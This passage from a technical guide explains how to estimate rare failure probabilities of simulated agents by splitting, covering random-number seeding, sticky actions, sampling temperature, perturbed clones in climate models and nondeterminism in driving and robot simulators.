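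This calculation fails if a fixed seed links the families. It also doesn't suit fixed effort, where all the runs of a stage compete for the same M places, so the families are not independent. The simplest remedy for fixed effort is to repeat the whole experiment, say 20 times with unrelated seeds, and use the spread of the 20 estimates.

### Streams, counters and keys

The usual way to keep clones independent is to give each one its own stream of random numbers. *Fluctuating Finite Element Analysis (FFEA)* describes a program that simulates large biological molecules and uses a generator called RngStreams. This generator provides many long, uncorrelated streams and can save the state of each, so a simulation can stop and restart without the risk of correlated numbers.

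Salmon and colleagues proposed a different design, the counter-based generator. An ordinary generator must compute its numbers in order because each state depends on the last. A counter-based generator computes the nth number directly as

x_n = b_k(n),

where n is a counter, k is a key that selects the stream, and b_k is a function that scrambles its input thoroughly, much as a cipher does. There is almost nothing to save, since the key and the counter fix every number. The generators in the paper have at least 2⁶⁴ streams, each with a period of at least 2¹²⁸. They passed a demanding set of statistical tests, including tests that mixed numbers from different streams to look for correlations between them.

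The one rule is to avoid accidentally using the same key and counter together twice. Salmon and colleagues suggest building them from quantities the simulation already has, such as an object's identifier and the current time step. A restarted simulation then gets the same numbers it would have had without the interruption. In splitting, however, all clones of a snapshot contain the same objects at the same time step, so they would all get the same numbers unless the key also includes something that differs between clones.

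Splittable keys provide fresh randomness after a branch. A function takes a key and a label and returns a new key, which can produce random numbers or further keys. Lecture slides from Florida State University recommend separate keys over dividing one counter into ranges, because there are then no ranges to manage. This suits splitting, where a clone may run for ten steps or ten thousand.

### Deriving each seed from a clone's ancestry

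With splittable keys, a single number can determine all the randomness in a splitting experiment.

1. Choose a master key and record it before the experiment starts.
2. For each starting episode, derive a key from the master key and the episode's number.
3. For each clone, derive a key from its parent's key, the stage, and the clone's number within the stage.
4. From each run's key, derive separate keys for the sensors, the other actors, the sticky actions and the agent's own choices.
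5. For each stage, derive one more key from the master key and use it only to draw the snapshots.

The clone's number in step 3 distinguishes clones of the same snapshot. The tester should assign these numbers before the stage begins. If clones instead take the next free seed whenever a computer becomes available, the estimate is still valid, but rerunning the experiment may give a different answer if the computers finish in a different order.

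Separate keys in step 4 stop a change in one part of the simulator from disturbing the rest. With a single stream, an extra sensor would use up random numbers that previously went to the pedestrians, and every later event would change.

The tester also keeps a log with one line per run, giving its parent, its snapshot and the level it reached. Six stages of 1,000 runs take 6,000 lines. An auditor can recompute all the keys from the master key, check that no two are equal, and repeat the multiplication behind the estimate. If a failure looks suspicious, the auditor can trace it back through its ancestors and rerun any part of its history from the stored snapshot. Unless the tester records the master key in advance, they could try twenty keys and publish the lowest estimate as the result of a single experiment.

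Applying a seed can have side effects. According to Shimmy, the seed function of its Atari interface also loads the game and sets its mode and difficulty. If a tester calls it after restoring a snapshot, the clone may return to the start of the game. The safe order is to seed first and then restore a snapshot that doesn't include the random generator's state.

### Generators hidden in the software

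This scheme works only for generators that the tester knows about. Older versions of MuJoCo could add noise to sensor readings by calling rand(), a C function that uses one generator for the whole program. MuJoCo's model loader set this generator's seed to 123 to generate random dots for surface textures. According to MuJoCo's older manual, changing the textures could therefore change the sensor noise.

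In splitting, if each restore reloaded the model, for example to bring back a weak motor, every clone would start with the same noise, as with any fixed seed. If the model stayed loaded, clones that ran one after another would get different noise, but several threads would draw from the same generator in an unpredictable order. MuJoCo removed built-in sensor noise in version 3.1.4 (April 2024). Its developers said the feature could not be seeded, was unsafe with several threads, and had no users they knew of. Users who want sensor noise now add it themselves, so they can give it its own key.

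A memory snapshot of a virtual machine copies the random-number generator of every running program, including some the tester may overlook. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) discusses this problem for cloud services, where clones of one machine may produce identical request numbers or cryptographic values that should be unique. *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021) notes that hardware random numbers may solve the problem for the operating system but not for the random-number libraries inside programs. If a coding agent has an open Python session, each clone's session could therefore generate the same "random" test data. The tester can reseed the session in each clone with a short command before the agent continues.

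A tester should reseed only the generators that represent chance in the assumed model. If the agent wrote a script that sets the seed to 42, that generator should keep its state, because the later numbers follow from what the agent did and a real run would get them too. *The Arcade Learning Environment*, an announcement of version 0.7 of the emulator, reports that some Atari games contain their own generators, which take their seeds from the console's state. These generators caused unwanted variation in 20% of the supported games until that version brought it under control. They are part of the console's memory, so a snapshot should preserve them.

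### Sticky actions

Sticky actions repeat the previously executed action with probability 0.25. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) proposed them in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* because the original Atari console had no source of random numbers.

This randomness matters only when the agent changes its action. If the agent keeps pushing the joystick left, repeating the last action makes no difference, and all clones stay together. When the agent does change, the new action starts after d frames with probability 0.75 × 0.25^d. Two clones have the same delay with probability 0.6, so they separate at 40% of such changes. After ten changes, there is a 0.6% chance that they have still received identical inputs. But if an agent has already committed to one direction, adding a level just before the collision doesn't help, because every clone will crash.

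Machado and colleagues also show how much noise can change an agent's results. In the game Asterix, sticky actions cut the average score of the Brute, an algorithm that finds a good sequence of actions and repeats it, from 6,909 to 308. The score of DQN, a neural-network agent that reacts to the screen, fell only from 3,501 to 3,123. According to the Farama Foundation, sticky actions are on by default in the v0 and v5 versions of the Atari environments and off in v4. A tester who measures an agent in v4 shouldn't turn them on just to make the clones diverge, because the estimate would then describe a different environment.

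### Sampling from the agent's own policy

Many agents choose their actions at random, and this is often the most useful source of fresh randomness. Each clone should sample its actions from exactly the probabilities that the deployed agent uses. Adding noise to the actions would make the clones spread out faster, but when failures are rare, even a little noise can cause most of the failures observed.

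Suppose an agent walks along a ledge for 200 steps and falls with probability 10⁻⁶. If a tester replaces its action with a random one in 0.1% of steps, and one of the four possible actions leads over the edge, the chance of a fall rises to about 1 − (1 − 0.00025)²⁰⁰, or 4.9%, nearly 50,000 times the true value. Machado and colleagues raise the same objection to random action noise in the game Q*bert, where a single wrong move can send the player off a pyramid. With sticky actions, the agent can at least stop moving toward the edge before it gets there.

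The usual way to make a language model's outputs more varied is to raise the temperature T, which changes each token's probability from q to a value proportional to q^(1/T). Suppose an agent deployed at temperature 1 chooses between a harmless command with probability 0.999 and a destructive one with probability 0.001, each a single token. The destructive command has probability 3.1% at temperature 2 and 0.0001% at temperature 0.5. From this one choice alone, a test at the wrong temperature could therefore overestimate the risk by a factor of 31 or underestimate it by a factor of 1,000. Other sampling settings, such as a rule that excludes the least likely tokens, need the same care.

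By contrast, adding noise that the real system has but the simulator lacks improves the model. If a robot's real camera is noisy and the simulated one is perfect, realistic camera noise belongs in every episode from the first step, whether or not the tester ever restores a snapshot.

Even with the right settings, the software between the agent and the language model can remove the randomness. To save money, test programs often store the model's replies and reuse them when the same prompt comes up again. All clones of a snapshot start with the same prompt, so they would all get the first clone's reply. Using a fixed seed in the requests can have the same effect. The tester should turn off this reuse after the branching point and give each clone's requests their own seeds, if the service accepts them.

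## Splitting when the agent and simulator have little or no randomness

In some tests, nothing random happens after a restore. In the earlier example of a driving simulator with scripted traffic and a fixed controller, only the starting conditions are random, such as the car's speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. Every clone therefore repeats its parent, so splitting can't be more precise than plain Monte Carlo with the original M episodes.

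The failure probability is still well defined as the chance of drawing starting conditions that lead to failure. A tester could resample whole episodes, which a later section covers. Climate scientists have the same difficulty because many climate models are deterministic, but they have found a way to keep branching mid-run.

### Perturbing the clones

In *Rare event computation in deterministic chaotic systems using genealogical particle analysis*, Wouters and Bouchet (2015) add a tiny random change to each clone's state and rely on chaos to separate the clones. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially on average until they are as large as the system's ordinary variation. If differences double every τ seconds, a change of size ε grows to size s in about τ × log₂(s/ε) seconds.

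They tested this on the Lorenz-96 model, a toy atmosphere whose variables form a ring, like weather readings around a circle of latitude. Each variable follows

dx_i/dt = x_{i−1}(x_{i+1} − x_{i−2}) + R − x_i,

where the product moves energy around the ring, R supplies energy and −x_i removes it. Wouters and Bouchet used 32 variables and estimated the probability that the total energy exceeds a threshold at a fixed time. Their algorithm is a relative of splitting without levels. It stops 1,000 runs at 64 preset times, copies those that have gained energy, drops some of those that have lost it, and corrects for this selection with weights. Each clone receives independent Gaussian noise in every variable. At a threshold where plain Monte Carlo had a relative error of 50%, the algorithm's was about 5%. Plain Monte Carlo would need 100 times as many runs to match that.

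In *Computation of extreme heat waves in climate models*, Ragone, Wouters and Bouchet (2017) applied the same idea to Plasim, a climate model with about 100,000 variables. They studied the average temperature of Western Europe over 90 days. Every eight days they copied the runs with the hottest recent weather and changed each copy's surface pressure by less than 0.01%. Six experiments, each using as much computation as 182 simulated years, gave estimates for heat waves that occur once in one to ten million years. An ordinary run of 1,000 years contained a single heat wave more than 2°C above normal, while an experiment with stronger selection produced several hundred with a fraction of the computation. The model was simplified, with permanent summer and no difference between day and night.

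### Which probability the perturbed runs estimate

A perturbation changes the system under test. If the levels are fixed in advance and every continued run receives a random perturbation of typical size ε, splitting gives an unbiased estimate of p_ε, the failure probability of a modified system in which every run receives such a perturbation when it first crosses a level. More runs bring the estimate closer to p_ε, which may differ from the original system's failure probability p.

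Wouters and Bouchet point out that adding weak noise throughout every run would make the method easier to analyse, because the noise would be part of the model and one could study its effect separately from the algorithm. They chose to perturb the states at the moment of cloning because this is simpler to program.

How close p_ε is to p depends on the size of the kick relative to the natural differences between episodes. Suppose a robot's sideways offset at the moment of the kick is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the robot fails if the offset exceeds 4.75σ, which has probability 10⁻⁶. An independent kick with standard deviation ε raises the total standard deviation to √(σ² + ε²).

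| ε/σ | Increase in standard deviation | p_ε/p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 1.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 4.4% | 2.6 |
| 1 | 41% | 390 |

A small increase in spread can greatly raise the probability of a rare failure. A tester with a few hundred runs would hardly notice a 4.4% increase in the standard deviation, but it would make the failure probability 2.6 times too high.

Ragone and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that, in a chaotic system with many variables, a perturbation should shift the statistics only in proportion to its size. They expect theirs to cause a shift of roughly one part in 10,000, far below the sampling error. This is reassuring for averages such as the mean temperature, but it doesn't by itself guarantee a small relative error for a very rare event. An absolute error of 10⁻⁴ would be a hundred times larger than a probability of 10⁻⁶.

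Wouters and Bouchet therefore checked the effect directly in two ways. First, they ran 10,000 ordinary simulations with kicks at the usual times but no copying or dropping. For kicks below a certain size, they found no significant change in the probabilities of high energies, though this check works only for events that plain Monte Carlo can measure. Second, they repeated the full algorithm with kicks half as large, and the estimates stayed the same even for rarer events. In the robot example, halving ε from 0.3σ to 0.15σ would cut the estimate by half, a clear sign that the kicks are too strong.

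The spread between runs is harder to judge for an agent than for a climate model. Chaos keeps a climate model's runs different throughout, but a robot's controller may steer every run back to the planned path. If the offset varies by 10 millimetres at the start but only 0.1 millimetres by the first level, a kick of 0.1 millimetres is tiny compared with the starting spread but would make the estimate 390 times too high. The tester should compare the kick with the spread of ordinary episodes at the point where the clones branch.

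A kick can also produce a state that the system would never reach by itself. For instance, moving a robot's foot slightly into the floor may cause a contact force that throws the robot upwards. Wouters and Bouchet suggest applying the kick a little before the branching point, so the system has time to settle. For a robot, a brief, weak push is probably safer than moving its parts directly.

### When clones separate too late

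A 90-day heat wave lasts long enough for many rounds of copying, and the clones can drift apart between rounds, but a rainstorm may pass before they differ noticeably. Finkel and O'Gorman (2024), in *Bringing statistics to storylines*, studied this problem in a version of Lorenz-96 with 40 variables arranged in a ring and adjustable random forcing. Their event was a burst of energy at one point on the ring, and they used the energy at that point as the score for adaptive splitting. They repeated the experiment 56 times at each noise level.

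Ordinary adaptive splitting worked well with strong noise. Using 3.4 × 10⁵ time units of simulation in total, the combined estimate was accurate for events with a return period (the average time between events) of about 10⁷ time units. When the noise was a twelfth as strong, most experiments barely got beyond the highest scores of their starting runs, and even the combined estimate was much too low for the rarest events.

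This happens because a run is cloned when its score first crosses the level, and by then the burst is already under way. Weak noise needs longer to separate the clones than the burst takes to peak, so each clone repeats its parent's peak and diverges only afterwards. A clone could score much higher than its parent only by producing a second, unrelated burst later in the run. Finkel and O'Gorman note that other researchers had seen the same failure when estimating extreme forces on an object in a turbulent flow, where swirls of fluid sweep past too quickly for the clones to separate.

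A better score could solve this problem. The ideal score is the probability of the event given the present state, which would rise well before the burst because it would reflect waves approaching from elsewhere on the ring. Estimating this probability usually takes a lot of simulation, which could be as much as splitting would avoid.

### Branching before the crossing

Finkel and O'Gorman kept the simple score and moved the branching point earlier. Their method, "trying-early" adaptive multilevel splitting (TEAMS), makes a clone as follows:

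1. Find the moment when the parent's score first exceeded the current level.
2. Go back from there by a chosen lead time, and continue from that earlier state with new noise.
3. If the clone reaches the level, add it to the population. If it doesn't, discard it and count the parent once more.

The tester therefore needs snapshots from before the crossing, so the simulator has to save its state regularly.

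The rejection in step 3 is necessary because a clone that branches early may never reach the level. To see how the details affect the estimate, suppose an episode consists of two coin flips, reaches the first level if at least one is heads, and fails if both are. Of the four equally likely outcomes, three reach the level and one of those fails, so the correct probability of failure after reaching the level is 1/3. The table gives the share of failures after a clone has replaced each run that reached the level.

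| Branching point | If the clone misses the level | Share that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the first head, as in ordinary splitting | Cannot happen | 1/3 |
| Always after the first flip | Count the parent again | 1/3 |
| Always after the first flip | Discard the clone and try another parent | 2/5 |
| Just before the first head | Count the parent again | 1/4 |

Discarding failed clones without counting their parents again makes the share too high, because it gives more weight to parents whose clones reach the level easily. For example, a run that starts with tails and then gets heads loses half its clones, while a run that starts with heads loses none.

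Branching just before the first head makes the share too low. A run that flips tails then heads can only produce the same sequence again, while the other runs can turn into it, so late crossings become too common. For an exact result, the tester must choose the branching time without looking at the parent's path, for example by fixing it in advance, and count the parent again after each rejection.

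TEAMS looks at the parent's path, since it measures the lead time back from the crossing. The resulting error was too small to see in Lorenz-96. The combined estimates agreed with a much longer ordinary simulation, within their 95% confidence bands, up to return periods of about 10⁷ time units at every noise level. Bursts in Lorenz-96 can happen at any time, so a shift towards later crossings probably matters little there. It could matter more for an agent with a time limit.

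Overall, TEAMS was about ten times as efficient as ordinary simulation, but most single experiments gave estimates that were too low and a few gave estimates that were far too high, so the results had to be combined. The best lead time grew as the noise weakened, from 0 for the strongest noise to 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 time units for the weaker settings. If one time unit represents five days of weather, those last three lead times are about three, five and seven days. With no noise, no lead time would be long enough, and the clones would have to be perturbed.

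Finding these values took many trial runs, so Finkel and O'Gorman looked for a way to estimate them with less computation. They started 16 copies from each of 48 states and measured how long it took for the distance between copies to reach 3/8 of the distance between unrelated states. This time was close to the best lead, and measuring it took only about as much computation as one and a half runs of the splitting algorithm.

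### Results in a climate model

In *Rare event sampling for moving targets*, Finkel and O'Gorman (2025) applied TEAMS to daily rainfall and temperature at one location in a simplified climate model of a planet covered by water. They added random noise to processes such as condensation and radiation, making it nearly as strong as they could without severely disrupting the deterministic model's statistics. The noise still made extreme rainfall somewhat heavier and lowered average temperatures, so the estimates apply to the model with noise added.

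| Cost of one experiment | Longest reliable return period, rainfall | Longest reliable return period, temperature |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 simulated years | 100 years | 150 years |
| About 40 simulated years | 300 years | 500 years |

The paper estimates that splitting reduced computation by a factor of five to ten. Ordinary simulation was more accurate for events with return periods shorter than the experiment's total simulated time. Estimates from single experiments could also be far from the true value, so the paper recommends running several.

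This version of TEAMS discards failed clones and tries other parents until the population is full again. The TEAMS paper describes the estimate as unbiased, but the coin example shows that this rule can favour some parents. The median of the paper's 48 experiments was close to the result of a very long ordinary simulation, so any bias from this rule was small compared with the differences between experiments.

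The best lead was 10 days for rainfall and 12 days for temperature, which varies more smoothly. The clones drifted apart faster in a more detailed version of the model, where the leads used were 4 and 10 days. The guide from Lorenz-96, 3/8 of the distance between unrelated states, also needed adjusting, because 2/3 worked better. A lead that works in one simulator may therefore be wrong for a more detailed simulator of the same system.

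### A case with an exact answer

Climate scientists also use early branching without levels, in a method called ensemble boosting. They pick a few extreme events from a long simulation, go back some days, and rerun each event many times with tiny changes. *A hybrid machine learning-analog framework for downscaling unprecedented climate extremes* (2026) uses 3,600 simulated heat waves around Paris that came from three originals. The reruns changed the humidity by amounts as small as rounding errors, 4 to 15 days before the peak. Reruns like these show how much worse an event could have been, but getting probabilities from them takes a further calculation.

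Finkel (2026), in *Routes to rare events with optimally timed perturbations*, worked out the best lead exactly for a very simple chaotic system, the tent map. Its state is a number z between 0 and 1, and each step replaces z with

T(z) = 2 × min(z, 1 − z).

Over a long run, z spreads evenly between 0 and 1. Finkel's event is z > 1 − 2⁻⁹, which therefore has probability 2⁻⁹, or 1 in 512. The kicks have a size of up to 2⁻¹⁴, and each step doubles the difference between two nearby states. After A steps, the clones cover an interval of width 2⁻¹⁴ × 2^A. This equals the width of the event region when

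2⁻¹⁴ × 2^A = 2⁻⁹, so A = 14 − 9 = 5.

| Lead, in steps | Clones that still reach the event | Part of the event region they cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 1/16 |
| 3 | All | 1/4 |
| 5 | All | All |
| 7 | 1/4 | All |
| 9 | 1/16 | All |

We can see why this works from the binary digits of z. Each step of the tent map removes the first digit and, if that digit was 1, flips all the others. A state in the event region starts with nine 1s. Five steps earlier, these nine digits, possibly flipped, came after five others, so the first 14 digits determined that the event would happen. A kick of size 2⁻¹⁴ changes only the digits after the 14th. Five steps later, each clone therefore still starts with nine 1s, but its other digits are random, exactly as in an independent example of the event.

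Suppose a tester wants to know what fraction of events exceed a severity of 1 − 2⁻¹². The true fraction is one in eight. With a lead of five steps, 2 of every parent's 16 clones exceed this value, because Finkel spaced the kicks evenly. With a lead of one step, a parent's clones cover so little of the region that either all 16 exceed it or none do, so the clones add no information beyond the parent's. In Finkel's experiment, an ordinary run of 65,536 steps supplied 128 parents, and the lead of five steps reproduced the true distribution of severity exactly, at the resolution he used.

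In a system with a steady doubling time, the same reasoning gives a lead of

doubling time × log₂(event size / kick size).

Halving the kick therefore adds one doubling time to the best lead. A tester who halves the kicks to check whether they distort the estimate should also branch earlier, or the clones will have less time to separate.

### Where the rule breaks down

The tent map is unusual because differences grow at the same rate everywhere. Finkel also studied the logistic map, x → 4x(1 − x), in which one step can multiply a small difference by anything from 0 to 4. With the same kick and an equally rare event, the best lead ranged from 3 to 8 steps, depending on the parent. Some clones also left the event region before the others had spread across it, so no lead was ideal.

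Finkel tried choosing a separate lead for each parent by maximising the entropy of the clones that still reached the event, which measures how evenly those clones spread over different severities. This worked well with few parents. But the most severe events of the logistic map are more common than an even spread implies, and with equal-width severity bins the method underestimated them however many parents it used. A single lead for all parents then did better.

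*Boosting Ensembles for Statistics of Tails at Conditionally Optimal Advance Split Times* (Finkel and O'Gorman, 2025) used a related measure that scores clones higher when they both stay extreme and differ from each other. In a simplified model of large-scale weather, scores were highest for leads of about one to three times the typical turnover time of an eddy, and these leads gave accurate probabilities for rare events.

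Event size is also harder to define for a robot than for the tent map, where the width of the event region equals its probability. A robot's state has dozens of dimensions, and the set of states that lead to a fall may be long in some directions and thin in others. Finkel does not say which measure of size would replace the width. For each parent, the boosting estimate takes the clones in the event region and computes the share that exceed a higher severity. It then averages these shares over the parents. Finkel notes that nobody has proved this estimate valid in general.

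### From storms to falls and collisions

Perturbed clones are useful for testing an agent only if its behaviour amplifies small differences. Some learned controllers do this. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested controllers from three training methods on simulated tasks with deterministic dynamics. When the simulated bodies received no commands, small differences between two runs did not grow. Under the trained controllers, two runs that began 10⁻⁴ apart diverged exponentially in the walking and running tasks. But two robots can be out of step while both stay upright, so a tester also needs to check whether the differences affect the chance of falling.

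A fall can amplify differences by itself. If a rigid body one metre tall balances on a point, with all its mass at the top, its tilt doubles about every 0.22 seconds while the angle is small. A sideways difference of 0.1 millimetres grows to 10 centimetres in about 2.2 seconds. If the robot made no corrections, 2.2 seconds would be a reasonable first guess for the lead. With a working controller, differences may shrink until the robot reaches the limit of what its motors can correct, and only then grow.

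Braking amplifies small changes in speed very little. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared from 20 metres per second stops after 25 metres. An extra millimetre per second of initial speed adds only 2.5 millimetres. If the car stopped 10 centimetres short of a pedestrian, a clone would need an extra 40 millimetres per second to hit them. With kicks of about one millimetre per second, this would practically never happen. Larger kicks would produce collisions, but possibly ones that the original system would not have.

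Thresholds can turn a tiny difference into a large one, but only in a few runs. Suppose the car's camera takes ten pictures a second, and the car starts braking at the first picture taken within 30 metres of the pedestrian. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 2 metres between pictures. Moving the car back one millimetre can delay braking by a whole picture and add almost 2 metres to the distance travelled. This happens in only about one run in 2,000, and in the others the clone does almost exactly what its parent did. Contacts can have the same effect, for example when a foot catches the edge of a kerb instead of just clearing it.

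The rules for choosing a lead may not carry over either. Finkel discusses a formula that other researchers derived for a system that noise pushes away from its average and a restoring force pulls back. The best lead in that system increases with the strength of the noise, whereas in Lorenz-96 it decreased. A robot that keeps correcting its course may resemble that system more than the weather.

A tester can use a small pilot study to choose the lead, which is how far back to restore a run. The tester takes some runs that came close to failure, restores each at several earlier times, and continues 20 kicked clones from each point, counting how many still reach the level and measuring how much their highest scores differ. A lead is useful if many clones still reach the level but their highest scores vary widely. The tester should fix the lead before starting the main experiment, so that the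 results can't influence the choice. If the clones match their parents at every lead, mid-episode branching won't help, and the tester has to vary the starting conditions instead.

This approach also needs a state that can change by an arbitrarily small amount. A language model that always picks its most probable next word takes text as input, and even an added space makes a different prompt, so the tester can't halve the change to check whether the estimate stays the same. Sampling the model's next word at random would make the clones diverge, but, as with any noise added to a policy, the estimate would then be for a different agent.

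## Simulators that give different results from the same seed

Other simulators have unintended variation, so two runs with the same seed can follow different paths. Driving simulators built on game engines are known for this. Whether the variation harms an estimate of the failure probability depends on its cause.

### Where the variation comes from

Rounding, which people often blame, can make runs with the same seed and hardware differ only if something changes the order of the arithmetic. A computer stores a typical number to about 16 digits and drops the rest, so most results are slightly wrong. But as Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, the same program on the same hardware makes the same error every time if it does its sums in the same order. In standard double precision, (0.1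 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A program that always adds from left to right always gets the first answer.

Parallel hardware can make a simulator give different results from the same seed. A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of small units. If the program adds the partial results as they arrive, the last digits of the total can depend on the order in which the units finish. Ordinary processors have a similar problem with threads, the parts of a program that run side by side, because the operating system decides when each thread runs and the timing varies. This can change a result by much more than its last digit. If one thread moves a car and another reads its position for a sensor, the reading may come before or after the move. At 20 metres per second and 20 steps per second, the two possible readings differ by one metre.

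Variable time steps can also make runs with the same seed give different results. In CARLA, a driving simulator, each step by default covers as much simulated time as the computer needed to calculate it, according to CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step*. BeamNG, another driving simulator, has a *Deterministic Mode* that keeps the physics step constant instead of tying it to rendering times.

With variable steps, anything that slows the computer changes the simulated physics. Suppose the earlier car, which needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, starts braking at the first update after a pedestrian appears. It travels up to 33 centimetres before braking at 60 updates per second, and up to 2 metres at 10 updates per second. If the pedestrian appears 26 metres ahead, the car always stops in time at 60 updates per second but hits the pedestrian half the time at 10.

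Path planners can also vary between runs. Many games find a pedestrian's route with an algorithm called A*, which repeatedly extends the most promising partial route. If the program breaks ties between equally promising routes at random, or by an order that depends on something outside the simulation, the pedestrian may walk around the other side of a bench. Chance and colleagues concluded from Unreal's documentation and code that CARLA's planner should break ties the same way each time, unless a change elsewhere in the software alters the order in which it stores the routes.

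### What Chance and colleagues measured

Their experiments used CARLA 0.9.6, now an old version. They set up six scenarios at a T-junction and repeated each 1,000 times. Cars and pedestrians followed fixed routes and every step lasted 0.05 seconds, so all repetitions should have been identical. Other programs ran alongside the simulator to load the processor and graphics card by up to 95%. The table gives the largest standard deviation across repetitions of any actor's position at any moment.

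| Scenario | All results | Before any collision, load up to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars that collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, who is hit | 59 cm | 1.5 picometres |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | 0.56 picometres | 0.56 picometres |

A picometre is a trillionth of a metre, so the pedestrians on their own repeated almost perfectly at every load. The 59-centimetre variation came after a car had hit a pedestrian. A second car, not involved in the collision, also began to vary about five seconds later.

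Chance and colleagues advise testers to end a run at the first collision. Splitting already does this when the failure is a collision. But if a light bump is only an intermediate level before a worse failure, the clones start at the point where this version of CARLA varied most.

Load affected the results even without a collision. Variation in the cars' positions stayed within the 1 centimetre that Chance and colleagues would accept until the load passed about 75%. Giving the simulator priority over the other programs reduced the variation but didn't remove it, so scheduling is probably only part of the explanation.

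An earlier check by the same group is more worrying. Out of 1,000 runs, 997 agreed to within 10⁻¹³ centimetres and three were off by more than about 10 centimetres. At that rate, a tester would have a 97% chance of seeing nothing wrong in ten runs, and a 74% chance in a hundred. The standard deviation can also miss the problem. Three runs in 1,000 that are 10 centimetres off give a standard deviation of only 0.55 centimetres, which would pass the 1 centimetre limit. If the failure being estimated has a probability of 10⁻⁶, three such runs in a thousand could easily supply most of the failures.

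### Newer measurements of flaky tests

Later studies looked for tests whose results change between runs, which software engineers call flaky. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) ran randomly generated tests ten times each and recorded whether the verdict changed on requirements such as keeping a safe distance from other cars. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) also used ten runs, but counted a scenario as flaky if the number of violations of any kind changed. They repeated the work with a newer version of CARLA in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*.

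| Simulator and driving system | Tests | Flaky | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in controller | 1,000 | 4–16% | Amini and colleagues |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1,000 | 0–6% | Amini and colleagues |
| CARLA, Transfuser | 100 | 0–40% | Amini and colleagues |
| BeamNG, built-in controller | 1,000 | 22–74% | Amini and colleagues |
| BeamNG, lane keeping on an empty road | 1,000 | 1% | Amini and colleagues |
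| CARLA 0.9.10.1, TransFuser++ | 128 | 31% | Osikowicz and colleagues |
| CARLA 0.9.15, TransFuser++ | 220 | 44% | Osikowicz and colleagues |
| MetaDrive, built-in agent | 1,000 | 0.3% | Osikowicz and colleagues |

The ranges cover different safety requirements. MetaDrive, a lighter simulator that researchers use to train driving agents, shows that a driving simulator can repeat its results almost perfectly.

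Osikowicz and colleagues also looked for the moment when two runs first differed. All 220 CARLA scenarios diverged, 217 of them within the first three observations that the driving system received, so the cause seems to lie mostly in how CARLA sets up a scenario, before much driving has happened. Osikowicz and colleagues don't report the traffic seed or whether they reloaded the simulated world before each run, so runs with a stricter set-up might have matched more closely.

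They report that the similarity between two CARLA runs fell below 10% after 12 seconds. This figure makes the runs look more different than they were, because the measure multiplies the similarities of all the observations and actions so far. There were about 480 of them by then, and 480 similarities of 99.5% multiply to 9%. The outcomes are better evidence that runs differ. In one motorway scenario, another car sometimes pulled ahead of the tested car before cutting in and caused a severe crash. In other runs, it was still behind when it cut in, and the tested car recovered from a milder collision.

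Robot simulators have further sources of variation. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, test a wheeled robot in the Gazebo simulator. Runs can vary with how long the robot's neural network takes to process an image and with delays in the messages between its programs. The real robot has similar delays, which affects whether the estimate should include them.

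### What CARLA and Isaac Lab guarantee

CARLA's developers have worked on the problem. Version 0.9.11 let users seed the background traffic and made the animations of pedestrian collisions repeatable, according to CARLA (2020). The documentation now promises the same outcome on every run under certain conditions:

- The simulator must run in synchronous mode, in which it waits for the tester's program before each step, and every step must have the same length.
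- The tester must turn on synchronous mode before loading the world, and reload the world before each repetition.
- Commands should go out in batches, because an overloaded server occasionally loses single ones.
- The background traffic needs a seed and its own synchronous mode.

This promise covers only whole episodes that start from a freshly loaded world, not runs continued from a snapshot. Version 0.10.0 moved all its vehicles to a new physics engine, according to CARLA's *release 0.10.0* (2024). The measurements above all come from other versions or don't name one, so they may not hold for 0.10.0.

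Isaac Lab is a robot-training framework that uses the PhysX physics engine. According to Isaac Lab's *Reproducibility and Determinism*, scenes made of rigid bodies and jointed robots give identical results on the same hardware with the same software version. This is not guaranteed for cloth or soft bodies. Results may also diverge if a program changes physical properties during a run, because the change can reach the graphics processor at an unpredictable time. Isaac Lab strongly advises users to randomize properties such as friction only during setup.

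That advice conflicts with splitting, since each clone needs the same friction as the episode it came from. One solution is to draw the snapshots for a stage first, build new environments with those friction values, and then load the saved states. But Isaac Lab sets its random generators to a configured seed whenever it builds an environment, so a tester who rebuilds for every stage has to supply a new seed each time. Otherwise, the same noise will repeat at every stage.

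### Language models and batching

Language models vary for a related reason. A server with many users processes their requests in batches. The size of a batch can affect how the software divides up long sums, and so the order in which it adds the numbers. The same prompt may then get slightly different scores for its next word, depending on how many other users sent requests at that moment. The calculation may be repeatable for a given batch, but the user doesn't see the batch, so the reply seems to vary at random.

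At temperature 0, a tiny rounding difference changes the output only if the two top-scoring words are almost tied, but a long text can contain enough near-ties for this to happen. If rounding flips the choice at one word in 2,000, a reply of 1,000 words has a 39% chance of differing somewhere, and the rest of the text can then differ too. This may explain part of the variation at temperature 0 in the 60,000 coding-agent runs described earlier. At higher temperatures, rounding still prevents exact repetition, but it usually adds little to the randomness from sampling.

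The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Since late 2025, vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running language models, have offered modes that do this but run more slowly. A tester who uses a commercial service usually can't switch on such a mode.

If an agent runs at temperature 0 in a sandbox with no other randomness, variation from batching may be the only thing that makes its clones diverge. Removing that variation would then make every clone repeat its parent. I would expect few clones to diverge this way, though, so splitting would gain little even if the variation were kept. The tester should treat batching the same way the deployed agent does. If the agent is deployed with the variation, it is part of the agent's behaviour, and the batches in the test should resemble those in deployment.

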